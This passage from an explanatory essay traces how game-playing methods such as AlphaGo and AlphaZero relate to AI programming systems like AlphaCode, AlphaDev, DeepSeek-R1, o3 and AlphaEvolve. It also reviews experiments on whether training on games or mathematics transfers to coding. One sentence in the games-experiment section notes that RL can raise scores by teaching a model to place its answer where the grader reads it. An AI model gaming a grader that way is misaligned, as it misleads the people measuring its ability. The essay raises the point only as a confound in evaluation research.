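4. A computer runs each program on the example tests printed in the problem and discards those that fail, usually about 99% of them.
5. The system groups the remaining programs by how they behave on extra inputs. It submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

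Out of a million programs, about 10,000 would pass the filter, far too many to submit. Grouping them by their outputs helps because correct programs all give the same outputs and so form one large group, while incorrect programs can be wrong in many ways.

AlphaCode solved 34.2% of a set of problems newer than its training data. In simulations of ten contests on Codeforces, a programming contest website, it ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, higher than 72% of recently active users. They suggest it compared better with active users than with contest entrants because stronger users enter more contests.

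One problem that AlphaCode solved was to determine whether typing one string of letters, but pressing backspace in place of some of them, could produce a second string. AlphaCode's program works backwards from the ends of both strings and drops two letters from the first whenever the last letters don't match. The problem statement doesn't suggest this method, and the researchers found no sign that AlphaCode was copying long stretches of its training data.

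Two details of AlphaCode's training resemble work on games. The contest data included wrong submissions, so the team labelled each submission as correct or incorrect during training, then always requested a correct one when generating programs. Li and colleagues compare this to a technique from AlphaStar. They also used a form of reinforcement learning called GOLD, which concentrates training on solutions to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. This suits contests because one correct program is enough. But GOLD used programs that people had written, so AlphaCode did not learn by trial and error as AlphaGo did. On simple Python problems, a version of the model without these refinements did about as well as OpenAI's Codex.

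### AlphaDev's sorting game

AlphaDev is the clearest case of a game-playing method reused in programming. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) turns writing very short programs into a single-player game. On each turn, AlphaDev adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor command such as copying a number from memory. The program so far runs on test inputs, and the reward depends on how much of the output is correct and how short or fast the program is. An extended version of AlphaZero chooses the instructions and learns from the finished games.

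Sorting a few numbers suits AlphaDev's method because a sorting program is easy to check. Three different numbers can arrive in only six orders, so a computer can test the program on all of them. AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and one that sorts five numbers in 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, it matched the human program's 28.

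In one case, AlphaDev saved an instruction in a step that computes the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev computed only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer.

The maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use, adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items. The new code sped up sorting by up to 70% for lists of five items, but by only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

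Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether they needed AlphaZero's method. They built a rival program that makes random changes to a routine and usually keeps the ones that help. It failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing, but when it started from a near-optimal human routine, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed list lengths and used less computing. AlphaDev kept its advantage on routines that handle lists of different lengths, which have to choose between several paths.

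AlphaZero's method can produce useful code, but other kinds of search can produce some of the same results. AlphaDev couldn't take a bug report or a contest puzzle as input, because its network accepted only assembly instructions and the state of the processor's memory. Someone had to turn each task into a game first, and for most software that is a large part of the programmer's job.

### DeepSeek-R1 drops the tree

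*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek trained a language model with verifiable rewards. The company started from a model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained one version, R1-Zero, by RL alone, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. This resembles the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, which removed human games from training, except that R1-Zero had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including mathematics and code.

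For each question, the model writes 16 answers and an automatic check scores them. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group, using

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where *r* is an answer's reward and *A* sets how strongly training reinforces it. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that each of these earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The group's mean does the job of the separate value network that earlier methods used to estimate the expected reward. AlphaGo relied heavily on its value network, so this change took DeepSeek further from AlphaGo's design.

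The results on four programming tests show where the training helped. DeepSeek built V3 on the same base but without this kind of long reasoning. R1 is the finished system, which DeepSeek built using what it had learned from R1-Zero, along with human-style examples and further rounds of training.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent contest puzzles) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
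| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports from real repositories) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider (edits in several programming languages) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero scored much higher than V3 in programming contests, but it was hardly better at fixing bugs in repositories and much worse at the code-editing exercises. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took a long time to run. Most of the recovery in the editing score came after the company added other kinds of data, including code engineering examples.

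DeepSeek also tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo. It had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used a value network to guide a search over these steps, and trained both the model and the value network on the answers that the search found. This did not scale up, for two reasons. An answer could continue in so many ways that DeepSeek had to limit how far each branch could grow, which left the search stuck on mediocre answers. The value network also had difficulty learning to judge unfinished reasoning, so repeated search and training did not produce the steady improvement seen in Go. Search did help a finished model answer questions if a good value network already existed.

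DeepSeek warned that its failure didn't prove the approach impossible, and other researchers soon built tree search into the training of language models. In *DeepSearch* (2025), each move in the tree is a block of 256 tokens, so an answer of 16,384 tokens takes at most 64 moves, fewer than a typical game of Go. But the tree is far wider, because there are vastly more ways to write 256 tokens than to place a stone, and the search can try only a small sample of them.

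### From hand-built strategies to learned ones

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) allows a closer comparison with the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. It covers several models that OpenAI trained with increasing amounts of RL to reason at length before answering. It also covers o1-ioi, which OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

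The o1-ioi system used a strategy that people had designed, much like AlphaCode's. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, generated 256 test inputs, and grouped the programs by their outputs. It then ranked the groups with a scoring formula that OpenAI had tuned on earlier contests. A later model, o3, did not use a hand-designed strategy like this. The table gives both systems' ratings in simulated Codeforces contests.

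| System | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training to reason at length | 808 | 11% of competitors |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with more RL on coding | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with its full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, with no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8% |

The hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by about 400 points, but o3 scored another 510 points higher without it. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings, so a 510-point gap means o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

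At the IOI itself, o1-ioi could submit only 50 programs per problem and scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the human field. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So o1-ioi had often written a good enough program but failed to select it as one of its 50 submissions. On the same six problems, o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. It often checked its work by writing a second, much slower program that was easier to get right, and comparing the two programs' answers. OpenAI had not programmed this strategy, which emerged during RL.

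In both cases developers removed something that people had designed, and the new system was stronger. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the removal, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo, and o3 had much more RL training than o1-ioi. OpenAI tested o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, using a version with more recent training data, though it checked that the problems were not in that data.

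AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but its tree search followed a fixed formula that engineers had programmed. OpenAI's o3 was pretrained on human examples but learned its own ways of checking its answers, and in that respect it relied less on methods designed by engineers than AlphaGo Zero did. OpenAI still had o3 write about 1,000 programs per problem and used a simple rule to choose which to submit, favouring those that had taken the most computing to produce.

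More RL also helped with repository tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. DeepSeek's gain on the same test was therefore probably small because the company had done little training on such tasks, as it said.

In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which would have earned a human team first place (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). According to OpenAI, the system had the same PDF and five hours as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the hardest one (Willison, 2025). The models could run code but had no internet access.

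An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the same event. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a combined time of 677 minutes, a result that would have placed it second among the university teams. The total can exceed the contest's five hours because it adds up the times at which a team solves each problem.

These contests show that AI was at least as good as a student team, but not that it was as cheap, because they limited time but not how many chips a company could use. AI reached this level about three and a half years after AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field. The basic method was still pretraining followed by RL, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek credited its contest results to tree search.

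### AlphaEvolve and evolving programs

Like AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms, but it uses a language model to do so. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system as a coding agent that pairs the company's Gemini models with automatic evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process as a form of evolution. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. High-scoring programs are more likely to be the starting point for the next round.

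The best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids ordinarily takes 64 multiplications, and a 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a large grid can be treated as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller ones. Splitting two 1,024-by-1,024 grids this way five times takes about 90% as many multiplications as the 1969 method, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the previous best for 38 of the 54 grid sizes that DeepMind tested and improved on it for 14.

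In 2022 DeepMind had worked on the same problem with AlphaTensor, which treated it as a single-player game and used AlphaZero's method. DeepMind later got many of its best results with a language model that proposes changes to code.

Hassabis has compared AlphaEvolve's search through possible programs to AlphaGo's search for the best move. In both, a neural network proposes promising options and a score is used to select among them. But AlphaGo Zero's network improved with each round of games, whereas AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same while the programs improve. Researchers had evolved programs by mutation and selection for decades before AlphaGo, so the idea didn't have to come from Go.

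AlphaEvolve's scores can take a lot of computing time. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using it to tighten a theoretical limit on how quickly computers can multiply very large matrices. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one graphics chip, so one chip could test only about 1,750 candidates a year. Each new program started from its parent's best solution to save work. The researchers then recalculated the final answer in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could have made a bad answer look good.

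Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had used algorithms improved by the system in critical parts of its infrastructure. This is valuable programming, but it still depends on somebody supplying a trustworthy score.

### Self-play for code

Programming has no natural opponent, but a model can set problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a pretrained language model that proposes tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a short program, its input and its output, with one of the three missing. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the model could be asked to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. Before the model attempts a task, a computer runs the proposed program to check that it works and always gives the same result for the same input.

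*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applied self-play to whole repositories. Its agents put bugs into existing software and learn to repair them, and the bugs become more complex during training. An agent might, for example, break the leap-year rule in a calendar program and then have to fix it. The method needs the repository's code and the other software it depends on, but no bug reports or tests written by people. On two sets of repository tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the agents improved steadily and did better than agents trained with human-written data. The researchers described their results as early.

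Bugs that the agent can sometimes fix give it something like AlphaGo Zero's evenly matched opponent, but the similarity is weaker than the term "self-play" suggests. Both programming systems started from models trained on human text, and the second also practised on software that people had written. Repairing a planted bug restores what the program used to do, so it gives the agent no practice at working out what a customer wants a program to do.

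### Did games bring expert programming sooner?

In a March 2026 retrospective, Hassabis argued for a strong link between AlphaGo and later AI systems. He called AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search methods to write formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check exactly. Together with a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis also wrote that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard a year later with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

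Hassabis's account of AlphaProof is good evidence that the methods transferred to mathematics. His claim about Gemini matters more for programming, since another version of Deep Think did so well at the ICPC. But he didn't name the techniques or report how Gemini performs without them, and he was writing for an anniversary of his own company's achievement. He also didn't mention AlphaCode, DeepMind's first well-known contest programmer, or AlphaDev, its most direct use of AlphaZero to write code.

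The author lists are firmer evidence that experience carried over. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on AlphaStar, worked on AlphaCode with Schrittwieser and Hubert. All three also worked on AlphaDev, as did David Silver. People who had run large RL experiments on games knew how to build the systems for them and what tends to go wrong. That knowledge is useful for training language models, but author lists can't show how much time it saved.

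Some of the algorithms were also tested on games first. DeepSeek's method of comparing answers simplifies PPO, an RL algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. OpenAI had tested PPO on Atari games and simulated robots, and laboratories later used it widely to train language models. Games were convenient for finding out which algorithms worked, but PPO links programming systems to work on Atari and robotics more than to work on Go.

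Monte Carlo tree search has a much closer connection to Go. According to *Learning to Play*, researchers showed in 2003 that a program could find reasonable moves by playing games out at random, without a hand-written formula for judging positions. Three years later, adding a tree search to these random games led to a breakthrough in computer Go. Yet the main programming systems use Monte Carlo tree search less than any other part of AlphaGo, as a comparison of their published designs shows.

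| System | Pretraining on human text or code | RL | Self-play | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaCode | Yes | Only on human solutions | No | No |
| AlphaDev | No | Yes | No, a game for one | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | No | Tried and abandoned |
| o3 | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | None during its search | No | No, evolution instead |
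| Self-play SWE-RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |

Every system in the table that can work from a problem written in English relied on pretraining, a method from language modelling. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the later RL depended on pretraining too. The company first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on its main test, a mathematics exam. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. A different 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers had specialised in mathematics, also improved, so size was not the only factor. DeepSeek thought its largest model did well partly because the model's pretraining data contained many worked solutions.

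Codeforces ratings rose from 808 for GPT-4o to 2724 for o3, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes most of the rise to RL. Pretraining supplied most of the early ability, and RL turned it into expert performance in programming contests. If work on games brought expert programming sooner, it probably did so by speeding up the RL stage.

### What a world without the game work might have lacked

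Codex would have been possible without AlphaGo, and pretraining would probably have arrived at about the same time. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, and a model can learn to predict text without playing a game.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers might have come later without the successes at games. Its basic form goes back to the early 1990s, and anyone with a good language model and a set of tests could have tried it. But researchers had to believe it was worth a great deal of computing, and those successes were among the best reasons to think so.

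The delay would depend on how many groups were likely to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three laboratories each have a 30% chance per year of making the method work. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the average wait is about 1.5 years. If one laboratory exists only because of the excitement about games, removing it lengthens the wait to about 2 years, a delay of five or six months. If two exist only for that reason, removing both lengthens the wait to about 3.3 years. This assumes that the laboratories work independently, but in practice one laboratory's success encourages the others.

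By early 2025, at least three groups had shown that training models to reason at length improves their programming and mathematics. Besides OpenAI's own work, its paper cites results from DeepSeek and from the developers of Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model. Both published after OpenAI had released o1, so they already knew that something like this could work. Their results are good evidence that the method was not hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that another group would soon have tried it if OpenAI had not.

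The effect of game results on AI funding is harder to trace. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, shortly after the company published its first results on Atari games, so game work may well have attracted investment before AlphaGo existed. AlphaGo can't have caused that purchase or the founding of OpenAI, which was announced with pledges of a billion dollars in December 2015, three months before the match in Seoul. In July 2017 China's government published an ambitious national plan for AI, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The timing fits the idea that the match influenced the plan, but a plan on that scale takes longer than two months to prepare. Deep learning's success with images and speech was also attracting money throughout these years.

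Work on games could even have slowed progress on AI programming. DeepMind put years of effort and a great deal of computing into the video game StarCraft, and OpenAI did the same with Dota 2. Without these projects, some of those people might have started on language models earlier. But they might also have learned less about running large experiments, or gone into another field.

Work on games most likely brought expert contest programming forward by between a few months and a couple of years, mainly by giving researchers experience with RL and confidence in large-scale training. This is a guess, and the historical record can't narrow it much. Papers and author lists show which ideas people used and where they had worked before, but not what they would have done without the work on games. The record also lacks some of the most important details, because OpenAI described o3's training only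 in outline and Google has published little about Deep Think's.

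## Experiments that train on games and test on reasoning and code

Researchers can test directly whether skills learned from games transfer to other tasks. They train a copy of a language model by RL on games, then give the copy and the original the same tasks, which neither has practised. If the copy does better, it probably learned something useful from the games. A good experiment also includes a copy trained by RL on something other than games, because almost any RL can raise a model's scores without making it better at reasoning or coding. For example, the model may learn to finish before it runs out of space, or to put its answer where the marking program reads it.

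### A hundred games and 3,100 puzzles

The most thorough recent experiment of this kind is in *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 362 game tasks for language models, ranging from puzzles and mazes to simplified Atari games. The model sees each position as a grid of characters, in which ♣ might be a tree and ≈ water, along with a legend and details such as its health and what it is carrying. It names an action, such as moving right, and gets a new grid.

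The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 100 of these tasks. For each of 100 updates, the model made 1,024 attempts in groups of 32, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above their group's average. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's average score on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319. It had clearly learned something about the games but was far from mastering them.

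The team used the same recipe to train one copy of the model on 100 hard mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems. All four models then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles about algebra, graphs, geometry and other subjects. Each model had three attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

| Training | Correct answers | Lead of the game-trained model, in points (95% interval) |
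|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | 7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% | 4.51 (3.62 to 5.40) |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.02) |
| 100 games | 63.48% | |

The team calculated the intervals by drawing 10,000 new sets of problems at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and working out the lead on each set. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. When an interval excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to luck in which problems were on the test.

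The intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. The team ran each kind of training only once, and a second run on different random games might have produced a model that scored two points higher or lower. The lead of 7.44 points over the original model would probably remain if the training were repeated, but the lead of 1.19 points over the model trained on mathematics might not.

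The trained model also outperformed the original on puzzles that aren't themselves games. On these 23 types of problem, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 48.52% to 58.12%. So practice at games improved performance on tasks that require one answer instead of a series of moves. This is skill transfer, which none of the programs from AlphaGo to MuZero had shown.

The comparison with mathematics is less convincing. The mathematics-trained model outperformed the game-trained one at limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. At the highest limit, it also solved slightly more problems in at least one of three attempts (74.74% against 74.19%), a difference within the margin of error. The games had an advantage in training because they can generate new situations indefinitely, while the mathematics and programming sets each contained 100 fixed problems. If those runs also lasted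 100 updates, each problem came up about a thousand times. The mathematics model's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, so it might have done better with a larger set of problems.

Some of the improvement may also have come from shorter answers. The original model hit the token limit in 22.55% of its attempts and the game-trained model in 6.54%, so the game-trained model finished about 16 more answers in every 100. If a little under half of those were correct, they would account for the entire gain of 7.44 points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that training on mathematics and programming also reduced unfinished answers, so this can't fully explain the differences between the trained models. Finishing within the limit is a useful skill, but it is different from the strategic thinking that people usually hope games will teach.

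### No gain on repository tasks

The team also tested the original and game-trained models on SWE-bench's repository tasks. The models had up to 50 turns to find and fix each problem. SWE-bench Pro contains longer and harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Original model | Game-trained model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
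| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to +3.30) |

After training on games, the model solved 36 of the Verified tasks, down from 48, and 51 of the Pro tasks, up from 46. Its total across all 1,076 tasks fell from 94 to 87. The interval for the Pro tasks ranges from a small loss to a moderate gain.

The interval for the Verified tasks only just reaches zero, so the games may have done harm. A second statistical test uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. The published results are consistent with 26 tasks that only the original model solved and 14 that only the game-trained model solved. If the games had made no difference, each of these 40 tasks would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the games made the model worse at fixing bugs, and no evidence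 that they made it better.

The results rule out a large benefit, since a gain of 7.44 points, as on Reasoning Gym, is well outside both intervals. A small benefit is harder to rule out. The Reasoning Gym gain was a relative improvement of about 13%, and the same relative improvement on the Pro tasks would be only about one point. Reliably detecting a change that small would take more than ten times as many tasks.

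SWE-bench scores for the copies trained on mathematics and programming would also help, but the team tested only the original and game-trained models on it. Perhaps 100 updates are too few to improve a small model at repository work, whatever it trains on, in which case the result would be weak evidence about games in particular. Ideally, a control copy would train on repository tasks for the same number of updates, to show that the experiment could detect an improvement.

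Scores on contest mathematics didn't improve either. The original model scored 78.55% on a set of recent contest problems, and the game-trained model scored 78.42%. The benefit was therefore fairly narrow, even among tasks with short, checkable answers.

### Three simple games and a gain on short programs

A different experiment did find a gain in programming. It builds on SPIRAL, a 2025 method that trains a language model by self-play on simple text games and rewards it only for winning. Because moving first can be an advantage, SPIRAL compares each result with the average result for that game and side.

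*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a win is too crude a signal for teaching reasoning that carries over to other tasks. A model may win at poker because it has learned that a king beats a queen, which is no help elsewhere, or because it lists the possible cases and works out the expected value of each, which could also help with mathematics or code. A reward for winning reinforces both equally.

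Their method has GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and adjust the reward according to

A = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

A_game is how far the result was above or below average. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and stays consistent during the game. In an invented example, a win is 0.8 above average. If the reasoning is half abstract (φ = 0.5) and improves steadily (ψ = 1), A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. If the model relied entirely on knowledge specific to poker (φ = 0) and its reasoning didn't develop (ψ = 0), A is zero and the win has no effect on training.

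Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an earlier model similar in size to the one in GlyphBench, on three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker), and Simple Negotiation (a trading game). They then tested it on HumanEval, the 164 short Python problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | HumanEval | MATH500 |
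|---|---|---|
| None | 67.93% | 65.80% |
| SPIRAL, all three games | 77.44% | 71.00% |
| STRATAGEM, all three games | 77.93% | 76.00% |
| STRATAGEM, noughts and crosses only | 78.54% | 76.40% |
| STRATAGEM, Kuhn poker only | 77.32% | 76.60% |
| STRATAGEM, Simple Negotiation only | 78.17% | 73.60% |

The ten-point gain on HumanEval is about 16 more problems solved. SPIRAL, which Feng and colleagues reran themselves, had already achieved nearly all of that gain. STRATAGEM's judgments of the reasoning added about half a point, less than one problem. They had a larger effect on mathematics, although some of the most striking results there come from very small tests. The score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest with 30 problems, doubled from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six.

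The choice of game made little difference. Noughts and crosses, poker and negotiation require quite different skills, but training on any one of them raised the programming score by nine to eleven points. If the model had learned from poker, say, to calculate expected values and used this in its programs, poker should have helped more than noughts and crosses. The similar gains suggest that any of the games would have produced most of the improvement. The team also tried several weights for ψ and got HumanEval scores between 76.59% and 77.93%.

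The games may have taught the model to read its instructions and answer in the required form. Qwen3-4B-Base had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. In noughts and crosses, it kept reasoning as if every turn were the first, and in poker it mistook a jack for a king. Such mistakes lose games, so practice at almost any game would discourage them. In HumanEval, the model is instructed to write one function and nothing else, so a model that follows instructions better will score higher without knowing any more about programming. A comparison with a copy trained for the same time on mathematics or general instructions would have tested this.

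The team also applied both methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions. On HumanEval, SPIRAL reached 81.10% and STRATAGEM 81.40%. This confirms that the judgments of reasoning contribute very little to programming. Because both models were trained on games, the comparison doesn't show how much the games themselves contributed.

### Why the game experiments disagree

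The two experiments started from very different models. Before any game training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, whereas the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 90%. Many easy improvements to the older model remained, and training on games was one way to make them. The newer model's developers had probably already made most of those improvements by other means.

The programming tests differ just as much. A HumanEval problem requires a single function, described in a few lines, which a model can write in one go, while a SWE-bench task involves a whole repository and may take dozens of turns. Training on games could therefore help with HumanEval but not with SWE-bench. Even if the gain on HumanEval came from real reasoning skill, it would be evidence about tasks that are easier than contest programming and very different from professional software work.

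Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite two more studies with positive results. In lmgame-Bench, models that practised Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) or Tetris improved at other games, planning problems and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ViGaL used arcade games to train models that can take images as input, and reported better scores on MathVista and MMMU, two sets of questions that come with pictures. These results make it more likely that games can teach something general, but none of the gains is in software. They also fit a pattern in which transfer is easiest to find on tasks that resemble the game. Sokoban is itself a planning problem, and an arcade game requires the model to interpret images.

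### Mathematics as a yardstick

Mathematics seems much closer to programming than noughts and crosses does, so if training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve programming, it would be surprising if training on games did. Researchers have studied the effect of mathematics training on programming more often than the effect of games, and their results also conflict.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. One set of problems, DeepScaleR, covers general mathematics. In the other, Countdown, the model must combine several given numbers to reach a target. The team then tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

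| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.12% | 64.80% | 67.46% |
| Base, after DeepScaleR | 82.00% | 39.20% | 60.60% |
| Base, after Countdown | 23.78% | 35.40% | 29.59% |
| Base, after both | 66.46% | 62.00% | 64.23% |
| Instruct model | 82.93% | 62.80% | 72.87% |
| Instruct, after DeepScaleR | 78.05% | 53.60% | 65.82% |
| Instruct, after Countdown | 79.88% | 61.20% | 70.54% |
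| Instruct, after both | 80.49% | 54.40% | 67.44% |

The average programming score fell in all six runs. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming require different kinds of reasoning, but the lower averages don't clearly show that mathematics training damages programming skill. After training on DeepScaleR, the base model's HumanEval score rose by 12 points while its MBPP score fell by 26. Both tests consist of short Python problems, so a real loss of skill should have lowered both scores.

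Another of the team's experiments suggests that many of these scores partly measure whether a question's format matches the model's training. They trained the base model on logic puzzles and then gave it the MBPP problems with three different templates, the standard text that goes around each question. The same trained model scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% depending on the template. These differences are larger than any of the transfer effects in the game experiments.

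Logic puzzles are also the closest thing in this study to games. In one set, the model had to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Training on this set lowered the base model's average programming score from 67.46% to 56.09%. Training on a set of grid puzzles left the score almost unchanged at 68.00%, and training on both sets raised it to 71.35%. The effect on programming depended on which puzzles were used, so testing only the first set or only the combination would have been misleading.

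Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with RL on mathematics alone. Its score on LiveCodeBench's contest puzzles rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. They also trained two other copies of the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Those copies also improved at mathematics, but their LiveCodeBench scores fell to 21.9% and 23.5%.

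This difference between RL and imitation makes sense, because RL reinforces answers that the model already produces, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did. So RL on a narrow subject may leave other skills more intact, though the results from Qwen2.5-7B show that it doesn't always.

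*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the models they were developed from. Those trained by RL on mathematics alone or programming alone improved more, on average, in the subject they had not been trained on. Training on mathematics raised scores by an average of 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming, while training on programming raised them by 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics.

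The results behind these averages were very uneven. Of the five models trained on programming, two gained 25 and 30 points in that subject, one gained about five, and two got worse. Both models with large gains were trained with the Absolute Zero method, in which a model sets its own tasks. Published models differ in many other ways, including their size and the exact data their developers used.

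Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject. The copy trained on mathematics improved at both mathematics and programming, but got worse at medical, legal and financial questions. Its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.81 points. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain across the subjects it wasn't trained on. This matters for professional software work because a programmer who builds a billing system, for example, also has to understand invoices and tax rules. If narrow training improves a model's code but weakens its grasp of such subjects, its work could get worse overall.

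### A choice between strategies

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to explain why such results conflict. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Whether training on mathematics helps with another task therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

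Their explanation is that RL mostly changes which strategy a model is likely to choose. They took 240 questions, collected 16 answers to each from Qwen before training and 16 after, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drop on programming questions. One question gives a list of numbers and asks for the smallest difference between any two that are at least a certain distance apart in the list. Before training, the model used three strategies in its 16 answers. Afterwards, all 16 used a method based on binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Self-play had narrowed AlphaGo's policy network in a similar way.

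A hypothetical example shows how this narrowing can help or hurt. Suppose a model facing a certain kind of programming problem tries every case 50% of the time, looks for a formula 30% of the time and uses binary search 20% of the time. Training on something else then favours binary search and trying every case, and the model stops looking for a formula. If the ratio between the two remaining methods stays the same, the model will now use binary search 20 / (50 + 20), or 29%, of the time. On a problem that only binary search can solve within the time limit, its chance of success rises from 20% to 29%. On a problem that needs a formula, its chance falls from 30% to zero.

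Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model carries out whichever strategy it chooses correctly, its chance of success after training is

P(strategies that are favoured and work) / P(strategies that are favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the model before training. The training helps if the favoured strategies work more often on the new task than the model's old mixture did, and hurts if they work less often. Success in the original subject doesn't determine which of these will happen.

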